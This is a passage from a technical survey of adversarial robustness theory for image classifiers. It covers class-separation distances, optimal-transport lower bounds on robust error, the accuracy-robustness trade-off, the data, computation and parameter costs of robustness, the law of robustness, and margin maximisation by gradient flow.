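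This classifier needs every image that could belong to each class. With only the training images, the same method gives the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that this classifier's robust radius at the training images is at least half the smallest distance between classes. For CIFAR-10, half that distance is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit. The nearest-neighbour classifier therefore fits the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly and robustly, but because it compares raw pixels, it gets fewer than half of new CIFAR-10 images right.

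Neural networks can reach higher robust test accuracy if their training includes the test images and labels. Yang and colleagues robustly trained standard architectures this way and reached robust accuracies of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. These architectures can therefore represent functions that classify nearly all the test images correctly, even under the attack used. This is good evidence that the function class isn't the cause of adversarial vulnerability at these perturbation budgets, but it doesn't show that a learner could find such a function without the test labels.

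### The lowest possible robust error

The smallest distance depends on just two images, so one mislabelled duplicate can reduce it to zero. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a way to measure how much such close pairs matter. If two images with different labels are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the adversary can turn both into the same image, so any classifier must get at least one of them wrong.

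Take $k$ images from each of two classes and match as many close pairs as possible, using each image at most once. If there are $m$ pairs, every classifier has a robust error of at least

$$\frac{m}{2k}.$$

With 2,000 images per class and 100 pairs, for example, the error is at least 100 out of 4,000, or 2.5%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves this minimum. For whole distributions, the matching becomes an optimal transport problem: pair up the probability of the two classes so that the fraction in pairs that aren't close is as small as possible. If that fraction is $C$, the lowest robust error is $(1-C)/2$. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof of the same formula, and *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) extends the approach to more than two classes.

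The bounds on real images are mostly zero at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets. For one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, Bhagoji and colleagues found a bound above zero only for budgets over 0.2. On MNIST, the bound was almost always zero below 0.5, the budget at which an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Pydi and Jog used a different pair of CIFAR-10 classes and found a bound of zero up to 40/255, five times the usual budget.

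The $\ell_2$ results are more surprising because distance between classes can't explain why CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST. The two CIFAR-10 classes are better separated, since an adversary needs a much larger budget to make them indistinguishable. But adversarial training stopped converging at a budget of about 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST, and the gap between trained networks and the theoretical minimum was especially wide on CIFAR-10.

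Pydi and Jog caution that the bound for the true distribution may be higher than the bound for a sample. They also calculated a bound after adding Gaussian noise to the images, as some training methods do. For CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 3, the noise raised the minimum error from 0 to 25%. But the noise added to each pixel value had a standard deviation equal to half the average distance between images of the two classes. Over 3,072 pixel values, the total noise is about 28 times that distance, so the result is little evidence about photographs that anyone could recognise.

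### A distribution where accuracy rules out robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

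A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all $d$ weak features has mean $\eta y$ and variance $1/d$. If $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the sign of this average matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature when $p=0.95$. An adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature by $2\eta$ against the label, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have in the other class.

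To see what this costs an arbitrary classifier, let $A$ be its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and $B$ its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its clean error is

$$\delta=pA+(1-p)B.$$

Now apply the shift to an input of class $+1$ with $x_1=+1$. The result looks exactly like a clean input of class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier answers $+1$, the right answer for the attacked input, only as often as it makes a mistake on such clean inputs. Averaged over both classes, its accuracy on attacked inputs with a right strong feature is therefore $B$. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on those with a wrong strong feature is $A$. Since this is only one possible attack,

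$$\text{robust accuracy}\le pB+(1-p)A\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The last step uses $p\ge 1/2$, which implies $(1-p)A \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,pA$. With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 1% clean error has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The limit is 76% at 4% clean error and 95% at 5%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% limit.

On this distribution, a robust classifier and a fragile one can both reach 95% accuracy on new inputs, but every classifier that reaches 99% is fragile. The strong feature gives 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Averaging 30% of the weak features also gives 95% clean accuracy, but only 5% robust accuracy.

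Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for $\eta=4/\sqrt d$ and $p$ up to 0.975, a linear classifier that minimises a standard clean loss over the whole distribution has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Using the weak features lowers the clean loss, so even a perfect optimiser would use them, and gradient descent is not the cause of the vulnerability here.

The conflict also depends on how we measure the adversary's change. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two Gaussian classes exactly. Suppose every feature has independent noise of variance 1, one feature has mean $\pm2$ depending on the class, and 400 others have mean $\pm0.15$. The classifier with the best clean accuracy uses all the features and errs on about one input in 6,400. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which here can shift every feature by up to 0.3, it errs on 94% of inputs. The best classifier against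 this attack ignores the 400 weak features and errs on 2.3% of clean inputs and 4.5% of attacked ones.

With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the classifier with the best clean accuracy is now also the most robust, with an error of 0.5% under attack. The adversary can't reverse all 400 weak features, because that would take a change of $\ell_2$ length 6. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between the norm that limits the adversary and the shape of the noise in the data.

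On other distributions, a robust and a fragile network can both reach high accuracy. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved this for data in well-separated clusters, where a robust network exists but gradient flow reaches a fragile one that also classifies new examples well. They chose separated clusters because no robust solution would exist without the separation.

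### Are photographs like this distribution?

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy seen in practice is not intrinsic to the task, because the image classes in the table above don't overlap at the usual perturbation sizes. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes do overlap, because a normally distributed feature can take any value and the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

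The measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sample from the Tsipras model would also have well-separated classes. With 3,072 weak features and $\eta=3/\sqrt{3072}$, the budget is about 0.108. Among 50,000 sampled points, the closest two from different classes would be roughly 3.8 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, or 35 times the budget, compared with 7 times for CIFAR-10. This is because any two points with thousands of noisy coordinates almost certainly differ a lot in at least one of them. The optimal transport bound for the sample would also be zero, although no classifier is both 99% accurate and robust on the distribution.

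As a control, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still four times the budget. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. So a robust function can also fit the random labels, though it can't predict anything about new images. The distances therefore show that robust and fragile classifiers can have the same training loss, but not that they can have the same accuracy on new photographs.

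Some evidence suggests that image classifiers face a conflict like the one in the model. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s, using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to its fitted curve, going from 60% to 80% accuracy reduces the $\ell_\infty$ change needed to fool a network by about two-thirds. But the 18 networks differ in architecture, and a pattern among existing networks can't rule out a network that is both accurate and robust.

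### What human vision shows

The labels give a better argument that photographs differ from the Tsipras model. In the model, a shifted input is indistinguishable from a member of the other class, so nobody could recover its label. A photograph of a dog still looks like a dog after a change of 8/255 per pixel value. If people label photographs correctly and give the same answers after any change up to that size, human vision is an accurate and robust classifier.

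Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. Andrej Karpathy, who labelled CIFAR-10 images by hand in 2011, estimated human accuracy at about 94%. Human vision is therefore evidence that a classifier can be robust at roughly that accuracy, but the last few percentage points of clean accuracy may still require fragile features, as they do in the Tsipras model.

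Small perturbations can also affect people's judgments. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people images for less than a tenth of a second and found that perturbations designed to fool networks also made people choose the wrong class more often. In a 2023 study without the time limit, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of an image and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0–255 scale.

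These results leave the existence argument mostly intact, because a slight preference between two pictures is a much smaller effect than mistaking a dog for a cat. The larger gap in the evidence is that researchers have tested people only with perturbations computed from artificial networks, since nobody can run projected gradient descent on a person. A network also usually looks more robust when the attack comes from a different model, so the true robust accuracy of human vision is unknown. It seems safe to say that it is far above that of an ordinary network, which had 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

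### A conflict that comes from too few examples

Accuracy and robustness can also conflict when a perfect classifier exists but the learner hasn't seen enough data. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues described such a case in 2019, using a task where the output is a number instead of a class. The correct output rises in equal steps, like a staircase, and stays level across every change the adversary can make. The staircase is therefore both accurate and robust, so there is no conflict with unlimited data.

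With few examples, ordinary training fits a smooth curve through the points that is close to a straight line and passes near every step, including steps with no examples. Robust training must also make the curve level around each example, and the smoothest curve that does so can miss the other steps badly. Because the fitting problem is convex, an algorithm can find its best solution, so poor optimisation can't explain the loss of accuracy.

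Raghunathan and colleagues proposed robust self-training, a remedy that uses unlabelled inputs. It involves training an ordinary model, using it to label the new inputs, and then training a robust model on all the data. The robust model then has to match the accurate one's predictions in regions where the original sample had no data. In their experiments this removed most of the conflict. Yang and colleagues tried a version that used only labelled data, and it did not close the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

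More data should remove the conflict if it comes from the sample, as this account holds, but not if it comes from the distribution, as in the Tsipras model. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images, and reduced it with the full dataset. That fits their model, but the full dataset is still a finite sample, and the loss of accuracy could shrink again with far more images.

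Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a lack of data is at least part of the problem. One of their adversarially trained networks withstood attack on about 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of the test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty is in getting robust classifiers to generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. On this view, many robust functions fit the 50,000 training images, but those images don't contain enough information to determine which of the functions will be accurate on new images.

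## What does a robust classifier cost in data, parameters and computation?

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, a learner may have too few examples to identify it, too little computing time to find it, or too small a network to represent it. Theorists have worked out these requirements for artificial tasks, and in several of them a robust classifier needs far more data, computation or parameters than an accurate one.

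### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task with two Gaussian classes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$ and $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. Each example is therefore a noisy copy of $\theta$ or $-\theta$. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise level $\sigma$ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, which is still low enough for a learner to reach 99% clean accuracy from one example.

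Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma=5$. The learner multiplies each of $n$ examples by its label and uses the average, $w$, as the weights of a linear classifier. The adversary may change every coordinate of an example by up to 0.5. A new example's score, multiplied by its label, averages about 10,000 before the attack.

| Examples | Clean error | Score lost to the attack | Robust error |
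|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 20,300 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | below 10⁻¹² | 10,800 | about 71% |
| 9 | below 10⁻¹² | 7,800 | about 1% |
| 25 | below 10⁻¹² | 5,800 | below 10⁻⁸ |

The gap comes from noise in the weights. The clean score is a sum of 10,000 products, in which the errors in the weights mostly cancel. The adversary shifts each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. Errors in the weights tend to make this sum larger because absolute values don't cancel.

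Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt n$. While noise dominates the weights, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the score, which averages $d$, by about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$. The learner therefore needs more than about $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples to keep the average score positive under attack. Because $\sigma$ grows as $d^{1/4}$, this number grows as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

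A better learning algorithm can't avoid most of this data requirement. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm given fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples has a robust error close to one half, which is no better than a classifier that ignores its input.

In the proof, $\theta$ is random and $z$ is the learner's best estimate of it from the examples. Given those examples, new inputs of class +1 are distributed around $z$, and those of class −1 are distributed around $-z$ in the same way. An adversary who subtracts $z$ from the first group and adds it to the second gives both groups the same distribution. The adversary's budget allows this if no coordinate of $z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, which holds when the learner has seen too few examples to know much about any single coordinate.

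The perturbation depends only on the examples, so it works against any classifier trained on them. Perturbations can therefore transfer between classifiers with different architectures and training algorithms.

The logarithm in the lower bound matters at realistic sizes. With one example, $\sigma=5$ and 10,000 dimensions, the largest coordinate of $z$ is typically about 0.78. The averaging classifier in the table fails at a budget of 0.5, but because that budget is below 0.78, the theorem does not rule out a better classifier.

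In experiments on images, too, a given level of robust accuracy took many more training examples than the same level of clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues found this by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN has over 600,000 training images, enough to see clean accuracy level off well before robust accuracy did. When they trained on all of CIFAR-10's training set, the gap between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images was about the same as the one Yang and colleagues later found.

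Bubeck and colleagues doubt that lack of data is the main obstacle. They proved that if a robust classifier exists for each of $N$ possible versions of a task, the number of examples needed to find one grows only as $\log N$. The chance that a bad candidate passes $n$ random tests falls exponentially with $n$, so a modest $n$ can rule out a huge number of them. The Gaussian task has essentially $2^d$ versions, so about $d$ examples are enough.

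This shows that such families don't require exponentially many examples, but it doesn't show that 50,000 photographs are enough. When $k$ adjustable numbers describe the possible distributions, $\log N$ is roughly $k$. If describing the photographs takes a generator with 10 million weights, the guarantee requires at least millions of examples.

### When no function in the class will do

A learner usually chooses a function from a fixed class, such as the functions one architecture can compute with different weights. This is called proper learning. Without an adversary, it works whenever the class has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The learner can pick any function in the class that fits a large enough sample.

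*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that this fails for robust learning. For a sample of $m$ examples, the construction uses $3m$ widely separated centres, all correctly labelled +1. Each function in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at one point near each of $m$ centres. No two functions share any of these points, which keeps the VC dimension at 1 or below.

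The data come from $2m$ of the centres, chosen so that one function in the class has no hidden points near them. The learner sees at most $m$ of these centres. Whichever function it picks has hidden points near $m$ centres, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which of the unseen centres will appear in the test. On average, the adversary can fool the chosen function on at least a quarter of the inputs. Montasser and colleagues combined such constructions for every $m$ into a single class for which no sample size is large enough.

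The constant function +1 would be perfectly robust here, but it isn't in the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that, for every class of finite VC dimension and every adversary, an improper learner (one that can output functions outside the class) can do nearly as well as the most robust function in the class. It trains robustly on many small subsets of the data, choosing each subset to correct perturbed points that earlier functions got wrong, and outputs a majority vote of the resulting functions.

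The bound on the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension, although it is much smaller for linear classifiers. Adversarial training of a fixed architecture is a proper method, and a majority vote of several networks is in effect a larger network. Under the theorem, robust training could therefore fail because of the architecture, even with unlimited data. But the classes in the proof are contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that standard image networks behave like them.

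### Tasks that are too hard to compute

A learner may have enough examples but no fast way to learn from them. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task where this happens for statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm repeatedly submits a function of an input and its label and receives the function's average over the distribution, to within a small error, without inspecting individual examples. Gradient descent largely fits this description because a gradient is an average over examples. Logistic regression and support vector machines fit it too.

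The inputs look like ordinary Gaussian noise except in a few secret directions. The two classes are far apart along those directions, so someone who knows the directions can classify robustly. But the averages of simple quantities along them, such as squares and cubes, match those of a Gaussian. A query therefore reveals almost nothing unless it lines up with the secret directions, and a high-dimensional space has too many directions to try.

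For this task, a fast algorithm can find a simple linear classifier that is accurate on clean inputs. A number of examples polynomial in $d$ also contains enough information to find a robust classifier. Yet any statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find one, even if the perturbation budget is small and the query answers are exponentially precise.

Clean accuracy can require far fewer resources than robustness. Suppose we add one coordinate to the inputs of a hard classification problem, equal to $+\varepsilon/2$ for one class and $-\varepsilon/2$ for the other. A linear classifier can read the label from this coordinate without error, but an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can flip its sign, leaving only the original, hard part of the input informative.

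The theorem doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, such as the nearest-neighbour classifier. Bubeck and colleagues expect that classifier to need exponentially many examples as well, because distances to the two classes have very similar distributions. A second paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), removed the restriction to statistical queries by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption. Its new task also has a classifier that withstands perturbations comparable in size to the inputs.

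Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan extended these results in 2019. In a simplified version of their idea, each input contains its unencoded label, followed by a random string $z$ encoded with an error-correcting code. The label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function that no fast algorithm can compute for typical strings. A fast classifier can read the unencoded label, but an adversary can overwrite it, so no fast classifier is robust. A classifier with unlimited time can be robust, because the code protects $z$ against small changes and the classifier can recover $z$ and compute $g(z)$.

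If $g$ is instead easy to compute with a secret key, a classifier that contains the key is both fast and robust, but no fast algorithm can learn to compute the labels from examples. Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that any task with a fast robust classifier but no fast way to learn one can be turned into a cryptographic tool, such as a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert.

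Human vision suggests that fast robust classifiers exist for images, so the relevant possibility is that they are hard to learn. If they are, the converse implies that photographs hide their labels about as well as a cipher hides a message. This makes the possibility seem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

It is hard to tell from training curves whether a network lacks data or computation. Either shortage could explain why adversarially trained networks are less robust on new images than on their training images, because a network can easily memorise examples even when the underlying rule is hard to find. More examples would fix a shortage of data, but they would not help a learner that can't find the rule in any reasonable time.

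### Robust functions may have to be more complex

In 2019 Nakkiran proposed that robust classification may require more complex functions than accurate classification does. He gave tasks on which a simple classifier can be accurate, even under random noise, but only a more complex one can be robust to an adversary.

A second model by Schmidt and colleagues has this property. Each class has a pattern of $d$ coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and the two classes have opposite patterns. Each coordinate of an example matches its class pattern with probability $1/2+\tau$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\tau=0.1$, 60% of coordinates match on average. A linear classifier that uses the true pattern and weights every coordinate equally has an average score of 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 98, so it almost never errs. An adversary who may change each coordinate by 0.25 can lower the score by 2,500,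 which nearly always causes an error.

Other weights don't help much. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no linear classifier has a small robust error for budgets above $3\tau$. But if the classifier first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1, changes smaller than 1 have no effect. With rounding, one example is enough to learn a robust classifier, while linear classifiers need about $\sqrt d$ examples even for the smaller budgets they can withstand.

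MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding a thresholding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. The original MNIST architecture could have learned the same thresholds. Building them in improved robustness even though it reduced the set of functions the network could represent, so robustness depends partly on which functions a network tends to learn and not just on how many it can represent.

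Binghui Li and colleagues proved a much larger gap in network size in 2022. They place exponentially many points in a flat sheet, far enough apart that no perturbation can turn one into another, and give them arbitrary labels. They then move each point slightly above or below the sheet according to its label. A linear classifier can label the points using this shift, but an adversary can reverse the shift. A robust classifier must therefore determine each label from the point's position in the sheet, which takes exponentially many parameters because the labels are arbitrary.

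Li and colleagues showed that a moderately large ReLU network can be robust on any given training sample from such data. The exponential size is needed only for robustness on new inputs. If the data lie near a $k$-dimensional surface, a network of size exponential in $k$ is enough, and in the worst case this exponential growth is necessary. These worst-case results concern data with no simple robust rule, whereas the labels of photographs are not arbitrary.

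### The law of robustness

Other theorems relate a network's size to its Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj studied two-layer networks with $m$ hidden units that fit $n$ random points with random labels of +1 or −1. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network has a Lipschitz constant of at least $c\sqrt{n/m}$ for some fixed $c$. If they are right, a smooth fit needs about one hidden unit per example, although far fewer units can fit the labels less smoothly.

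Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any kind of model with $p$ parameters of moderate size. The inputs have length about 1 and must satisfy a concentration condition like the Gaussian inequality described earlier, or be a mixture of distributions that do. Let $s^2$ be the average variance of the label when the input is known, which measures label noise. If the average squared error on the training data is at most $s^2-a$, with $a>0$, then up to constants and logarithms

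$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{a}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips and the function must fit them exactly. By concentration, a function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before seeing the data, is close to its average almost everywhere when $d$ is large compared with $L^2$. The average is at least 1 away from at least one of the labels +1 and −1, and $f$ takes that value with probability at most about $e^{-d/(2L^2)}$. About half the examples have that label, so the probability that $f$ fits them all is at most about $e^{-nd/(4L^2)}$.

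A model with $p$ parameters contains infinitely many functions, but if the parameters are bounded, one can divide the range of each into $K$ small steps. Every function in the model is then close to one of $K^p$ representatives. The probability that any smooth representative fits the labels is at most

$$K^p e^{-nd/(4L^2)}.$$

This is tiny unless $p\log K$ is at least about $nd/(4L^2)$, which rearranges to $L\ge\sqrt{nd/(4p\log K)}$. Bubeck and Sellke use the same argument for approximate fits, but bound how well a function can correlate with the label noise.

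For a data set the size of CIFAR-10, $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$. A network with $p=10^7$ parameters gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000\times3{,}072}{10^7}}\approx3.9,$$

and about $1.5\times10^8$ parameters bring the figure down to 1. The dropped constants and logarithms are large enough to change the conclusion. With a million steps per parameter, $4\log K$ is about 55, and 3.9 becomes 0.5. A bound below 1 is useless, since two inputs of length 1 are at most 2 apart and any function that fits opposite labels on them has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version with every constant written out, which includes a further factor of 1/512.

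Even the uncorrected figure of 3.9 would not explain the vulnerability of ordinary networks. A function with this Lipschitz constant could keep the right sign for all changes of size up to $1/3.9$, or about 0.26, in units where a typical input is at distance 1 from the average input. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel value corresponds to at most about 0.13 in these units. The law therefore does not rule out a network with 10 million parameters that is robust at this budget.

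Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with real experiments, though they called the comparison highly speculative. In MNIST experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the digits are assigned an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of their 784 pixels, the law gives an estimate of 1 million to 10 million parameters. This is closer to the experimental results than the 10,000 or so given by the classical rule of one parameter per example, but the range is wide and the jump occurred below it.

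Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust networks for ImageNet may need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, compared with $10^8$ to $10^9$ in the robustly trained networks of the time. Their estimate assumes that the effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, though they question whether such estimates suit their setting. Multiplying 40 by ImageNet's 14 million images would give about $6\times10^8$ parameters, which existing networks already had.

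### What the law assumes

The law applies only when the labels are noisy and the model fits the noise. If the correct label is a simple function of the input, a small smooth model may reproduce it perfectly. When the labels are noisy, training can stop before the model starts to fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law then doesn't apply.

Low noise also weakens the bound. If 2% of labels are flipped at random, the variance $s^2$ is about 0.078. The factor $a/s$ is then at most 0.28, even for a perfect fit, and the figure of 3.9 falls to 1.1. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating hard examples as if their labels were noisy, but the theorem does not justify this. Ruiqi Gao and colleagues proved a related result in 2019 without random noise. However, it applies to models that can robustly fit every possible labelling of well-separated points, which is more than a classifier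 of photographs has to do.

A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't measure how common adversarial examples are. It is the function's steepest slope anywhere, and the function may be steep only in tiny regions around a few noisy training points. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope over the distribution is exponentially small. Most new inputs could then be far from any steep region, even though the law holds.

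The bound also depends on the concentration condition. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped that condition in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and obtained a bound that grows as $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. For the CIFAR-10 numbers, this is only 0.07. They also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but for CIFAR-10 $n^{1/d}$ is $50{,}000^{1/3072}$, or about 1.004.

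Peter proved that the original rate also holds for distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian, such as those with independent Laplace coordinates, if the number of parameters times a logarithm is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For 50,000 examples this limit is about 3 million, so a network with 10 million parameters exceeds it. Above the limit the proof guarantees only a weaker bound, and Peter constructed data for which the original rate fails in very large models.

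### Networks with arbitrarily large weights

Bubeck and Sellke's proof limits the size of the weights, so it did not settle the original conjecture, which allows weights of any size. The proof divides each weight's range into a finite number of steps, which is impossible if the weight can be arbitrarily large. The restriction is necessary in general, because a single unlimited real number can encode a choice among an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with huge weights that violates the law, though it uses an unusual nonlinear function in place of ReLU.

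In July 2026 Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. For a ReLU network of width $m$ that fits random labels,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ c\sqrt{\frac{n}{m\log(Cmnd)}}$$

with high probability, where $c$ and $C$ are constants. The proof covers the possible functions rather than the possible weights.

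A ReLU unit is flat on one side of a hyperplane and sloped on the other, so its output has a kink along the hyperplane. After merging units that share a hyperplane, one can write the network as a linear function plus terms

$$\alpha_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x-t_j),$$

where each $u_j$ has length 1 and no two hyperplanes are the same. Choose a point on hyperplane $j$ that lies on none of the others, and cross it in the direction $u_j$. Every other unit is linear near that point, so the slope of the whole network jumps by exactly $\alpha_j$. If the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, its slope stays between $-L$ and $L$, and therefore $|\alpha_j|\le2L$.

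Two units with weights of a million and minus a million on the same hyperplane cancel in the merging step. If their hyperplanes differ slightly, only one unit is on in the thin strip between them, so the network is extremely steep there. A smooth network therefore has a description with moderate coefficients, whatever its original weights were, and the covering argument works on that description. For inputs on a sphere, the bound on $\alpha_j$ includes an extra factor that depends on the hyperplane's position, and the inputs must have at least three dimensions.

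Shmalo leaves open whether the logarithm is necessary. The argument fails for smooth activations because they have no kinks. Two nearly identical smooth units can have very large coefficients of opposite sign and add up to a function that varies gently. For general activations, Shmalo proved the conjectured rate at width one and in some ranges at other small widths, but most cases with more than one hidden unit remain open.

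The law is a lower bound, so a large network may be much less smooth than its size allows. Bubeck and Sellke showed that $n(d+1)$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit, by placing a gentle bump around each training point. Shmalo gives a similar ReLU network with $2n$ hidden units and a Lipschitz constant below 5. Both constructions memorise the examples and output zero far from them, so they fit the training data robustly but don't classify new inputs.

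Shmalo also trained networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty on large weights to encourage smoothness.

| Hidden units | Measured Lipschitz constant | $\sqrt{n/m}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

The width increased sixteenfold, but the measured constant fell by only 14%. Smoother networks of these widths may exist, because the penalty is an imperfect substitute for smoothness and training may not have found the best solution.

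Peter cites 2023 work by Simone Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. In their setting, these models remain non-robust however many parameters they have. Another simplified model of a neural network, with a symmetric activation, does become robust once it has about $nd$ parameters. Having enough parameters for a robust solution therefore does not guarantee that training will reach one.

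## When does gradient descent choose the non-robust classifier?

The case for blaming training is strongest where other explanations fail, as they do on the clustered data studied by Frei and colleagues. On these data, gradient flow produces a non-robust network even though a robust one with the same architecture exists. When the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule learns a robust classifier from the same examples, so a shortage of data or computing time can't explain the result.

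The proof that gradient flow fails here relies on an earlier theorem about the direction in which a network's weights grow.

### Where gradient flow ends

The theorem applies to homogeneous networks. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by $c>0$ multiplies the score by a fixed power of $c$:

$$f_{c\theta}(x)=c^L f_\theta(x).$$

A two-layer ReLU network has the score

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

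where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ is its output weight. Doubling all of these quadruples the score, so $L=2$. Scaling the weights never changes the sign of the score, so a homogeneous network's answers and robust radius depend only on the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$.

Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights is enough to lower the logistic loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and what matters is the direction they settle into. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, worked this out for gradient flow. Suppose that at some moment the logistic losses of all the training examples add up to less than $\ln 2$. One misclassified example would contribute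 at least $\ln 2$, so every example is now on the right side. From then on the loss tends to zero, and the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the problem

$$\text{minimise }\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Solving this problem is the same as maximising the parameter-space margin,

$$\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i\, y_i f_\theta(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

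because the network that reaches a score of 1 with the smallest weights also reaches the highest score with weights of a fixed size.

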